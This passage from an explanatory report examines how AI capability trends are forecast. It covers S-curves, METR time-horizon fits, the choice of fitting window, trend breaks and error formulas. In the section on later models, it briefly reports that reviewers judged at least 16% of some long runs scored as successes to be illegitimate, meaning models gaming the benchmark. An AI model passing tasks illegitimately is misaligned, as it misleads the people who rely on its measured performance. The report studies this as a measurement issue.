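Setting *x* to one half at *t*mid fixes the constant and gives the rearranged formula above. Averaging over many tasks smooths out the jumps, provided the tasks have similar midpoints and speeds.

ByteDance presents this as one mechanism that would produce the curve, and lists conditions under which it fails. A bottleneck that blocks everything that depends on it breaks the mixing assumption and can produce long plateaus or several separate rises. Tasks with very different midpoints still average to a smooth curve, but the fitted midpoint and steepness then depend on the length of the run. Log time is also the wrong scale for work tied to a fixed schedule, such as work that relies on data that arrive once a day.

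For forecasting, the derivation's most important limit is its assumption that the set of pieces an agent could ever solve stays the same throughout the run. If a longer run brings new pieces within reach, the ceiling rises. ByteDance therefore warns against treating the ceiling from a short run as a permanent upper bound.

### Hours, compute and release dates

In EdgeBench's formula, *t* is the number of hours within one run of one model, not calendar time, so the formula cannot by itself predict when AI will reach a given capability. It can help a client decide how long to leave an agent running.

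Progress over calendar time appears as the gap between different models' curves. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, averaged 39.3 points after 12 hours. Opus 4.8, released by Anthropic at the end of May, had 39.0 after two hours. The formula has no term that could have predicted that jump. A forecaster who wants a date has to fit a second curve across successive models, as ByteDance did to get its three-month doubling time for learning speed.

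The same S-curve appears with training compute on the horizontal axis. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) studies reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. Its formula is the log-sigmoid with GPU-hours (hours on one graphics chip) in place of working hours, plus a term for the model's starting score. The researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on maths problems, and the extrapolation closely matched the results up to 100,000.

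Three repeat runs of the same method gave fitted ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, on a scale where 1 means solving every problem. Changing the method moved the ceiling much further. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and larger training batches also raised it, and some methods that looked better at small compute budgets had lower ceilings.

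Such a ceiling applies only to one training recipe. To get a date from it, a forecaster would have to predict how quickly developers will add compute and when they will change the recipe, which they do often.

An S-curve fitted to release dates is the only one of these curves that gives a calendar date directly, but it has the weakest basis. Each point is a different model, trained with different methods and a different amount of compute. The fitted ceiling is supposed to be a limit on the whole field, and the forecaster usually estimates it from a dozen or so points.

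### Two ceilings for the same scores

The ceiling is hard to estimate even under EdgeBench's controlled conditions. *EdgeBench* gives six average scores for Opus 4.8, at two-hour intervals. The table compares them with two log-sigmoid curves, with ceilings of 55 and 60. Each curve's steepness and midpoint are chosen to minimise the squared errors.

| Hours | Actual score | Ceiling 55 (*β* = 0.98) | Ceiling 60 (*β* = 0.67) |
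|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 39.3 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 45.6 | 45.1 |
| 6 | 48.1 | 48.3 | 47.9 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 50.7 | 50.9 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 51.8 |
| 72 | – | 54.3 | 57.3 |

The curve with the lower ceiling fits better and is never off by more than 0.2 points. The curve with the higher ceiling is off by up to 0.6, but its typical error is 0.36, slightly less than the 0.390 that ByteDance reports across its own log-sigmoid fits. Most readers would call either fit excellent, since the *R*² values are 0.999 and 0.993.

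By 72 hours the curves are three points apart, but the difference matters more to a client with a fixed target. A score of 54 would take about 47 hours on the curve with a ceiling of 55 and 20 hours on the curve with a ceiling of 60. A score of 56 would take 39 hours if the ceiling is 60, and the agent would never reach it if the ceiling is 55.

*R*² is a poor guide here because most of the variation in the scores comes from the steep rise at the start, so any curve that follows the rise gets a high value. Information about the ceiling comes from the slow gains at the end, where a slightly shallower curve with a higher ceiling looks almost the same as a steeper curve with a lower one.

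These data are also favourable because both curves have their midpoint at about 45 to 50 minutes, so all six scores come from the upper half of the S. A forecaster who has seen only the lower half knows far less. Fixing several plausible ceilings, refitting the other parameters for each, and showing the client how much the forecast changes is safer than reporting one best fit.

### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

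For S-curves in calendar time, forecasters normally use the logistic function:

*h*(*t*) = *L* ÷ (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *h* could be the time horizon, *L* is the ceiling, *t*₀ is the date of the midpoint and *k* is the initial growth rate. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so *h* is approximately *L* × e^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀)), which is exponential growth.

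The growth rate is *k*(1 − *h* ÷ *L*), where *h* is the measure, *L* is its ceiling and *k* is the initial growth rate. At 1% of the ceiling, the measure is growing at 99% of its initial rate, and at 10% of the ceiling, it is growing at 90% of that rate. The slowdown becomes obvious only near the midpoint, where the rate has fallen by half.

The early data also cannot determine the ceiling and the midpoint separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves the early part of the curve the same. A forecaster can repeat that step indefinitely without contradicting the early data.

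The table adds a ceiling to the earlier example, in which a 4-hour horizon doubles every four months and the target is 32 hours. The current level and pace stay the same.

| Ceiling | Wait for 32 hours |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| 400 hours | 12.3 months |
| 40 hours | 18.6 months |
| 30 hours | Never |

With a 40-hour ceiling, the doubling time would so far have lengthened only from 3.6 to 4 months. The interval around METR's January estimate was much wider than this difference, so a forecaster could easily miss the change.

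Cases in an epidemic grow exponentially at first and level off as the disease runs out of people to infect. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* points out, an epidemiologist can do better than extrapolate the case count, because the speed of spread, the recovery rate and the number of susceptible people can all be estimated separately. Those estimates can then be used to work out where cases will level off. AI forecasters know some of the inputs, such as the cost and construction time of data centres, but have no equivalent of the number of susceptible people.

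Without that knowledge, people tend to expect the bend too soon. The same blog post shows a series of official forecasts that annual solar power installations would level off at about their current rate, but installations kept growing. The United Nations made a similar mistake with falling birth rates, repeatedly projecting that the decline was about to flatten out.

### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

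The best-known attempt to find where AI progress begins to slow is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), by Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania. It fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where it stops getting steeper and begins to flatten, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. METR had earlier tried an S-curve too, and placed its inflection point far in the future.

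A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the inflection date implies a ceiling. *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread, gives METR's estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, as 90 minutes. METR later raised its estimate for GPT-5, released that August, by 55% to 214 minutes, so the original estimate was about 138. Linear interpolation between 90 and 138 minutes gives about 110 minutes on the inflection date, 6 June, which puts the ceiling at roughly 220 minutes (3.7 hours).

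METR and Ge and colleagues got such different answers from similar data partly because they measured errors differently. METR minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so being 10% out counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, so being 10% out on a 150-minute horizon (15 minutes) counts 900 times as much as being 10% out on a 5-minute horizon (half a minute).

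The 2025 models therefore almost entirely determine the fit in minutes. For example, a logistic curve with the same inflection date and a ceiling of 220 minutes, drawn through the 59 minutes that METR originally measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gives about four seconds on the day OpenAI released GPT-4. METR's estimate for GPT-4 is 3.5 minutes. The curve is too low by a factor of about 50, but the error is less than 3.5 minutes, so it barely affects a fit in minutes.

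It is mathematically valid to fit a curve to either METR's time horizons or their logarithms, but logarithms suit these data better. Ordinary least squares assumes that every point has the same scatter. The uncertainty in METR's estimates grows with the horizon, so that assumption is closer to true on a logarithmic scale.

The same choice affects the comparison between curves. Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential, both in square minutes. But METR had not fitted its exponential to minutes, and the logistic curve has one more parameter. Both errors were also measured on the data the curves were fitted to. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say the comparison is not fair.

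Whether a curve has an inflection point depends on the vertical axis. A logistic curve plotted in minutes has one, but on a logarithmic axis the same curve bends downwards from the start and has none. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026) makes this point about AI measures in general, arguing that the steady line of the Epoch Capabilities Index and the upward curve of the time horizon are essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis.

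A better test for a quantity that has been growing exponentially is whether its doubling time is getting longer. On the curve drawn through Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the doubling time would have been about 70 days in the early years, 140 days at the inflection point and more than 400 days by late November 2025.

### What the next models did

At least one measurement above the ceiling was public five weeks before the date on the preprint. In early January 2026, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode with one of METR's researchers, quoted a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Ge and colleagues' list of models ends just before that model.

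METR changed its tasks in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage, to compare it with later measurements, gives about 5.7 hours.

| Measurement | Horizon | Implied ceiling | Horizon ÷ ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | 4.8 hours | 3.7 hours | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Time Horizon 1.1 | 5.3 hours | 5.7 hours | 0.9 |
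| Claude Opus 4.6, Time Horizon 1.1 | 12 hours | 5.7 hours | 2.1 |
| Best public models, November 2026 | 27 hours | 5.7 hours | 4.7 |

The Opus 4.5 result is inconclusive, because its original interval started at 110 minutes and on the new tasks it falls just below the adjusted ceiling. Opus 4.6, released within days of the preprint, was at about twice the ceiling, although its interval was very wide and the low end, 5.3 hours, was slightly under the ceiling. The November figure comes from another new set of tasks, so the ratio of 4.7 is only approximate, but a change of tasks can't easily explain a gap this large.

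Neither cheating by the models nor systematic error in human completion times is enough to defend the ceiling. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on Time Horizon 1.1 tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. That inflates the newest horizons, but Opus 4.6's horizon would have to fall by more than half to reach 5.7 hours. The error in human completion times, which ErnestScribbler examined, would shift the ceiling and the horizons by the same factor, leaving their ratios unchanged.

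The doubling time has not lengthened as the curve required, since Kinniment and colleagues put it at 110 days. Astral Codex Ten lists the fit first among S-curves that forecasters identified too early.

The result counts against this particular ceiling, but it does not show that progress has no ceiling. The horizon would look much as it does now if the midpoint were still a few doublings away. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares curves, including one that saturates, and gives a similarly cautious conclusion in its title.

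### Stacked S-curves

Ge and colleagues also suggest that AI progress is a series of S-curves, one for each major technique, and that the series can look exponential as long as new techniques keep arriving. This argument does not depend on the June 2025 date.

Their model has two parts. The first is the ability of the base model, which comes mostly from more data and larger models. The second is reasoning, the training that teaches a model to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI introduced it with o1-preview in September 2024. Ge and colleagues multiply the two:

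horizon = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning)

Base and reasoning each follow an S-curve over time, and *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ are constants. The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. Multiplication fits the idea that reasoning adds little to a weak model and a lot to a strong one. In the fit to METR's data, the base curve reached its midpoint in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was projected to reach its midpoint in June 2026. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

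They also prove a general result for a product of evenly spaced S-curves. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rate of the product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts. With three similar S-curves, the product starts at three times the rate of a single curve. It slows to about twice the single-curve rate after the first curve passes its midpoint, to about the single-curve rate after the second, and to almost nothing after the third. Growth can continue long after the first technique stops contributing, but it slows at every step. To keep the doubling time constant, developers would need to add new techniques about as often as old ones stop contributing.

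Aircraft speed records plausibly follow this pattern. According to Astral Codex Ten, three or four generations of engine each improved until they reached their limits, and then a better type took over. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h, when no country had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

This argument identifies an assumption that exponential forecasts usually leave unstated. Extending METR's line for three years assumes that researchers will keep finding improvements as large as reasoning. They have done so for the past several years, but the fitted line doesn't show whether they will continue. Ge and colleagues say that answering that question requires knowledge of the field, and they leave it open.

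The stacked model has forecast progress better than the single S-curve, though it was still too low. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, GPT-5's time horizon of 138 minutes would have grown to about 6.7 hours by July 2026, when the exponential and the stacked curve were expected to diverge. Adjusting for the change of tasks raises that to about 10.4 hours. Opus 4.6 had passed 10.4 hours by February, so progress was ahead of both curves well before they diverged.

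The preprint calls continued exponential growth "a plausible viewpoint" and presents the S-curve as an alternative. A later version has a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and its abstract still puts the inflection point in the past. Its stated aim is to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast. The evidence for that fragility is much stronger than the evidence for the title's claim.

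*METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) expects a slowdown for a related reason. It notes that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year by early 2026. It expects the slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of developers' spending on compute. Developers can increase their spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total budgets only while it is a small share of them. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when growth was still about tenfold a year.

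When a forecaster has no good account of the process behind a trend, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the trend will probably last about as long again as it has so far. In one simple version, a trend that has run for *T* years has a *t* ÷ (*T* + *t*) chance of ending within the next *t* years. Counted from 2019, the AI trend was seven years old in 2026, which gives it a 22% chance of ending within two years. This estimate depends heavily on the starting date. The faster trend that began around 2024 is about three years old, which gives it a 40% chance.

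## How the fitting window changes the forecast

In METR's January 2026 data, the time horizon doubled every 196.5 days across models released since 2019. The doubling time falls to 130.8 days if the fit starts in 2023 and to 88.6 days if it starts in 2024. The three fits use the same results for recent models and differ only in the fitting window.

The table converts these figures into dates for reaching a horizon of 167 hours, or one working month. The starting point is Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes. The target is 31.3 times as long, or 4.97 doublings away.

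| Window starts | Doubling time | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 976 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days (95% interval 107 to 161) | 650 days (532 to 800) | September 2027 (May 2027 to February 2028) |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 440 days | February 2027 |

The longest and shortest windows give dates almost 18 months apart, and both dates fall outside the range for the middle window. METR's interval accounts for variation in the sample of tasks but not in the starting year. An interval is most needed for the 2024 window, but METR didn't publish one.

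The gap between the dates forecast from two fitting windows is the number of doublings multiplied by the difference in doubling time. Here that difference is 108 days, so each doubling widens the gap by about three and a half months.

| Target | Doublings | From 2019 | From 2023 | From 2024 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 2.6 | April 2027 | October 2026 | July 2026 | 9 months |
| 167 hours (one working month) | 5.0 | July 2028 | September 2027 | February 2027 | 18 months |
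| 2,000 hours (one working year) | 8.6 | July 2030 | December 2028 | December 2027 | 30 months |

The choice of fitting window changes the doubling time by a factor of 2.2, while the errors in human completion times that ErnestScribbler tested change it by less than 10%.

Cotra faced this choice of fitting window in January 2026, when METR's original tasks put Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes. By the end of 2026, it would have grown to 20 hours at the pace since 2019, 26 hours at the pace since 2023 and 62 hours at the pace since 2024. Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours was between the first two figures, and the 80th percentile of about 40 hours was well below the third. In November 2026 METR measured 27 hours, though on different tasks.

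### The tasks and the models also matter

A change of tasks affects short windows more than long ones. METR's table compares the original suite with Time Horizon 1.1:

| Window starts | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

The 2023 line became steeper because the estimates fell for GPT-4, at the start of that window, and rose for Opus 4.5, at the end. In the 2019 window, GPT-4 is near the middle, where moving a point up or down hardly changes the slope. Changing the tasks alone moves the 2023 window's forecast for the working-month target from February 2028 to September 2027.

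The 2019 figure is also only a partial check on the new tasks, because METR re-estimated just 14 of its 33 models and did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The line fitted from 2019 therefore combines old estimates for the early models with new estimates for the later ones.

Forecasters also differ in which models they count. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) projects METR's 80% horizon to the end of 2030 from a line fitted to the 10 models, out of 32, whose names contain "gpt". This rule excludes every model from Anthropic and Google, as well as OpenAI's o3, and leaves a gap of almost 15 months between GPT-4o in May 2024 and the next model in the fit.

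The odd selection made little difference in this case, since the 10 models gave a doubling time of about seven months and all 32 gave 6.8. The window started in 2019 and covered nearly seven years, so the gap between GPT-2 and the 2025 models largely determines the slope, whichever models come in between.

The choice of fitting window has a large effect on the forecast. O'Neill and colleagues projected that by 2030 AI would be about 200 times as capable as GPT-5, measured by its 80% time horizon. If that horizon instead doubled every 130.8 days, METR's pace for the 50% horizon since 2023, it would grow about 5,000-fold in the 1,608 days from GPT-5's release in August 2025 to the start of 2030.

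### What a short window costs

A long window may average over a period of slower progress that has ended. A short window avoids this, but it contains few models, so a single unusual release can tilt the line. For a straight line fitted by ordinary least squares, the uncertainty in the slope is:

standard error of the slope = *s* ÷ √*Q* ≈ (*s* ÷ *L*) × √(12 ÷ *n*)

As in the earlier formulas for a fitted line, *s* is the scatter, *n* is the number of models and *Q* is the spread of release dates. *L* is the length of the window. The second version assumes evenly spaced releases.

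Doubling the number of models within the same window reduces the standard error by 29%. Doubling the length of the window with the same number of models halves the standard error. A longer window usually includes more models too, so at a steady rate of releases the standard error is inversely proportional to *L* to the power 1.5, where *L* is the length of the window. Starting the window in 2024 instead of 2023 would therefore make the standard error about 90% larger.

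Widening METR's interval for the 2023 window by the same proportion gives a rough 95% range of 70 to 120 days for the 2024 window. This overlaps with the 2023 window's range of 107 to 161 days, so the large difference between the two doubling times could be mostly noise.

### When good and bad years accumulate

The regression formula assumes that models scatter around a fixed line. If one release is far above the line, the next is expected to fall back towards it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, instead used a random walk with drift. Each year's progress is an average rate (the drift) plus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever the last one ended, so a lucky year raises the level permanently.

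Their forecast takes the latest value and adds the average yearly change over the past *m* years, multiplied by the number of years ahead, *τ*. If *K* is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, the error has two parts:

1. The future shocks add up. After *τ* years their total has a variance of *K*²*τ*.
2. The estimated drift is slightly wrong. An average of *m* yearly changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*. The forecast multiplies the drift by *τ*, so this part of the variance is *K*²*τ*²/*m*.

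Adding the two gives:

error variance = *K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

For a forecast four years ahead, two years of data give a variance of *K*² × (4 + 16/2), or 12*K*². Seven years give *K*² × (4 + 16/7), or about 6.3*K*². The table gives the square roots, which are the typical errors.

| Years ahead | Two years of data | Seven years of data | Drift known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2*K* | 1.1*K* | 1.0*K* |
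| 4 | 3.5*K* | 2.5*K* | 2.0*K* |
| 10 | 7.7*K* | 4.9*K* | 3.2*K* |

The length of the fitting window hardly matters for next year's forecast. When the forecast horizon *τ* equals the window length *m*, error in the estimated drift and future surprises contribute equally to the forecast error, and beyond that the drift error is larger. With two years of data, the drift is therefore the larger source of error in any forecast more than two years ahead.

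The random walk also means that extra models released within the same period do not improve the estimate of drift, the average yearly change. That estimate is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years, so it does not use the points in between. If a developer released twice as many models in the same two years, the error in the drift would stay the same, whereas in a regression it would fall by 29%.

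Extra points do help to estimate *K*, which the formula treats as known. Farmer and Lafond show that when *K* is estimated from the same data, the average squared error is larger by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), and is finite only if *m*, the number of changes, is more than three. With two yearly changes, a 95% range four years ahead extends 44 times the estimated *K* in each direction, which is too wide to be useful. Splitting the same two years into eight quarterly changes cuts that to about eight times, provided the quarterly shocks are independent. Seven yearly changes give about six times.

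Farmer and Lafond tested the method on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. From each past date, they used the five most recent yearly changes to forecast every later year for which they had data, making more than 8,000 forecasts in all. The random walk was on average more accurate than a fitted line, especially at short horizons. Errors grew as the forecasts reached further ahead, much as the formula predicts after an adjustment for the tendency of good years to follow good years. Some trends changed abruptly, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless.

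Those are costs in dollars, and AI time horizons may behave differently. The formula is still a useful check on a forecast that fits a line to 18 months of releases and extends it to 2030.

### Using data from before a trend break

If the rate of progress changed at a known date, the obvious response is to discard everything earlier. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that this is often a mistake. Older data bias the forecast towards the old rate, but they also reduce its variance, and the smaller variance can be worth the bias. They found that a forecaster should use more of the older data in three situations:

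- The change in the trend was small.
- The data became noisier after the change.
- Little time has passed since the change.

Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, worked out the trade-off for a random walk whose drift changes once, for a forecast one step ahead. Suppose the drift changed by Δ a year, *b* years ago, and the window is *m* years long. The share of the window from before the break is (*m* − *b*)/*m*, so the estimated drift is off by Δ times that share. Combining this bias with Farmer and Lafond's formula gives the expected squared error *τ* years ahead:

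*K*²*τ* + *τ*² × [*K*²/*m* + Δ² × ((*m* − *b*)/*m*)²]

The first term is the same for every window, so the comparison depends only on the square bracket. If the yearly rate changed two years ago, the bracket is *K*²/2 for a two-year window and *K*²/7 + 0.51Δ² for a seven-year window. These are equal when Δ is 0.84*K*, so the seven-year window gives the better forecast, at any distance ahead, if the rate changed by less than 0.84 of a typical yearly shock.

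Fitting METR's data from 2019 onward gives 1.9 doublings a year, while fitting it from 2024 onward gives 4.1. The difference (2.3 when calculated from unrounded rates) understates any break in the trend because the longer window includes the recent years. The longer, seven-year window would be the better choice only if the typical yearly shock exceeded 2.7 doublings, a factor of more than six. Shocks that large are unlikely, since METR described its original trend as smooth. If progress sped up by as much as the difference between the fits, the recent data are the better guide.

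That argument is partly circular, because the size of the break is estimated from the same few recent models. Pesaran and Timmermann warn that forecasters usually estimate both the date and the size of a break poorly. They also recommend a window with at least two to three times as many observations as the model has unknown parameters. A straight line has two parameters, so it needs at least four to six models. Two separate lines and a break date have five parameters, so they would need at least 10 to 15. METR had new estimates for only 11 frontier models in January 2026.

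Forecasters can avoid relying on a single window by fitting several and averaging the forecasts. Pesaran and Pick calculated the effect for a series of 100 observations whose drift changes 10 observations before the end. When the change was as large as a typical shock, averaging gave a lower squared error than using all the data, by about 31% of the variance of a single shock. When the drift did not change, averaging increased the squared error by less than 1% of that variance. In their test on weekly returns from 20 stock-market futures, averaging also had the lowest error overall, but many of the differences were not statistically significant.

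Averaging the growth rates from METR's three windows gives a doubling time of 125 days and a forecast that the time horizon will reach one working month in August 2027. Averaging the three dates instead gives October 2027, because the slowest window affects an average of dates more than an average of growth rates.

### Did the trend break in 2024?

The most thorough public test comes from Epoch AI, in the April 2026 study that also compared rules for choosing models. It used four measures:

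- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several maths benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a single straight line, one used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and one was a line with at most one bend. The other five accelerated throughout.

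To compare the curves, Epoch fitted each one to the early data and scored its predictions for later models. It then added one more observation, refitted the curve and repeated the process until it had used all the data. This expanding-window test is closer to what a forecaster does than measuring how well a curve matches the data it was fitted to. Epoch decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each fitting window.

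Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions for the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their scores rose two to three times as fast. Their time horizon therefore doubled in a third to a half of the time it took for non-reasoning models.

Epoch also checked whether the ranking depended on a few data points by removing single observations or blocks of 10% of the data. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models, so the study gives strong evidence of a speed-up on those three measures but does not establish the current growth rate. Epoch fitted its curves without the later data, but the people who thought of splitting models by reasoning already knew that reasoning models had done well, and no refitting can remove that weakness.

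WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch suggests this may be because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and maths, where a computer can check the answer. Developers have focused on this work because they can automatically reward a model for getting it right. A client whose work is harder to check has less reason to choose the short window.

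### How firm is the break date?

Epoch AI separately estimated when the trend changed. The best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch links both changes to reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning.

The dates only roughly fit that explanation. The first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out five months after the break in the ECI, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had already set new records in May 2024. Either the break date is off by several months, or something other than reasoning started the speed-up.

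Epoch's scores for older models are also much less certain. GPT-4 has an ECI of 125.8 with an interval of 114.6 to 132.7, which spans 18 points. Gemini 3 Pro's interval spans seven. GPT-3.5, which Epoch used to extend the record back to March 2022, scores 118.6 with an interval of 104.3 to 122.2. The best score rose by about four points a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, then by nearly 17 points a year from GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro. If GPT-3.5's true score were at the bottom of its interval and the others stayed the same, the earlier rate would be 11 points a year, and the change in pace would be much smaller.

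Measurement errors could also produce a break in both series at once. In the ECI, benchmarks with steep slopes separate models of similar ability more sharply. Many newer benchmarks test multi-step reasoning, maths and code, the skills in which reasoning models improved most. As these tests replace older ones, the index increasingly measures what developers are training for, so steady progress in general ability could look like a sudden acceleration.

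Something similar could happen within METR's suite, which combines very short software tasks with longer ones. A long task usually requires many steps to go right, so a small improvement at each step can raise the success rate a lot. As the frontier moved from the short tasks to the long ones, the same yearly improvement would have added more to the measured horizon. If so, the ECI and the time horizon are not independent evidence of a break, because both moved to harder reasoning tasks at about the same time.

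The flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes on the scale of human task time is a less convincing explanation for the speed-up. Fithian's ability scores do not depend on that scale and still rise in step with METR's horizons, so the flat stretch cannot explain much of the speed-up. The timing does look right, though. On METR's new tasks, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about 57 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 82 days. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, each doubling took about 113 days.

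WeirdML is the only one of Epoch's four measures built from a single benchmark, and the only one without a break. This fits the measurement explanation and Epoch's explanation about training equally well. A stronger test would run old and new models on one fixed set of tasks of a single type and check whether the break remains. Until someone does this for both measures, two breaks in the same year should count as little more than one piece of evidence.

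### A possible break in late 2025

A second break may already have followed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, using Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably accounts for much of the gain.

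Estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method. An estimate of 1.1 means there is hardly a break, and it falls below the 95% interval, which starts at 1.5. The choice of method therefore again matters more than the published interval suggests. METR also noted that Anthropic's scores had previously risen relatively slowly and that its models might be overfitted to the benchmarks. Either could make the acceleration look larger than it is. Outsiders can check little of this because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

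If this break is real and extends to other developers, even a window that starts in 2024 mixes two rates of progress. A window that starts in October 2025 would avoid that but would cover barely a year. Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 estimate of 110 days falls between METR's January figures for the 2023 and 2024 windows, and gives no sign that the time horizon was growing twice as fast as before.

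### Choosing a break after seeing the data

Adding a break never makes a curve fit worse, because a line that can bend can also stay straight. A better fit is evidence of a real break only if the improvement is larger than chance would produce. How much improvement chance would produce depends on whether the forecaster chose the date of the break before looking at the data.

The standard test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, compares the fit with and without a break at a date fixed in advance. If there is no break, it gives a false alarm 5% of the time. A forecaster who picks the date after looking at the chart has in effect tried many dates and kept the best. With 10 independent tries, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. Statisticians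 have since developed stricter tests for breaks at unknown dates.

Another common safeguard is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises a curve for every extra parameter. Epoch used it to decide whether its trend line should bend. A bend adds two parameters, a date and a change of slope, but the penalty is mild when there are few models. With 14 models, a bend improves the BIC once it reduces the sum of squared errors by 31%, and a freely chosen bend can achieve that by following a few unusual releases.

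Choosing the start of a window by eye has the same problem. The steepest line usually starts at the end of a quiet period, when the frontier has fallen below its long-run trend and is about to catch up, so part of the apparent speed-up is a return to that trend.

Selection can also happen when choosing which data series to show. O'Neill and colleagues started with 298 data series for a chart of doubling times in AI. They kept the 158 that passed four filters, including a reasonably good exponential fit and a fairly narrow interval, and chose 12 of those for the chart. All 12 grow exponentially, but series that didn't were unlikely to be included.

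### A routine for comparing windows

A forecaster cannot remove the choice of window, but can make it before seeing the results and show how much it matters:

1. Choose at least three windows before fitting anything, and write down a reason for each. One could use all comparable data, one could start with GPT-4 in March 2023, and one could start with the first reasoning model in September 2024.
2. Use the same tasks, the same rule for including models and the same starting level in every fit, so that only the window changes.
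3. Give the client the doubling time, the number of models and the forecast date for every window, including any that look wrong.
4. Remove the newest model, refit each line and report how far the date moves.
5. Keep the same windows at the next update. If a new one seems necessary, add it without dropping the old ones.

Between March 2022 and November 2025, 14 models set a new record in Epoch's public ECI scores, counting only the better of two that OpenAI released on the same day. The next table shows how the slope of a straight line fitted to those records changes across four starting dates.

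| Window starts | Models | Points a year | Points a year without the newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 14 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| January 2023 | 13 | 12.7 | 12.4 |
| January 2024 | 12 | 16.0 | 16.2 |
| January 2025 | 6 | 12.6 | 10.9 |

Progress appears to speed up steadily across the first three rows, but in the fourth it is back at the level of the second. The 2024 window starts just after a quiet period, so its line includes all of the catch-up that followed. No model had beaten GPT-4's score for almost a year until Claude 3 Opus did so by less than a point in February 2024. A forecaster who stopped at the third row would tell a client that the next 10 points will take seven and a half months. The 2025 window gives nine and a half months, or 11 without Gemini 3 Pro.

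## Curves that accelerate

In METR's January 2026 data, fitting windows that start later give shorter doubling times. Progress may have sped up at one or two dates, or it may be speeding up continuously, in which case no fixed doubling time describes it. Forecasters call growth superexponential when its doubling time shortens over time, which makes the curve bend upwards on a logarithmic axis.

### Why doublings might get shorter

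The horizon could accelerate even if an agent's underlying ability improved at a steady pace, because each doubling may be easier than the last. Moving from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may take new skills, but an agent that can already plan a year-long project, check its own work and recover from mistakes may need little more for a two-year one.

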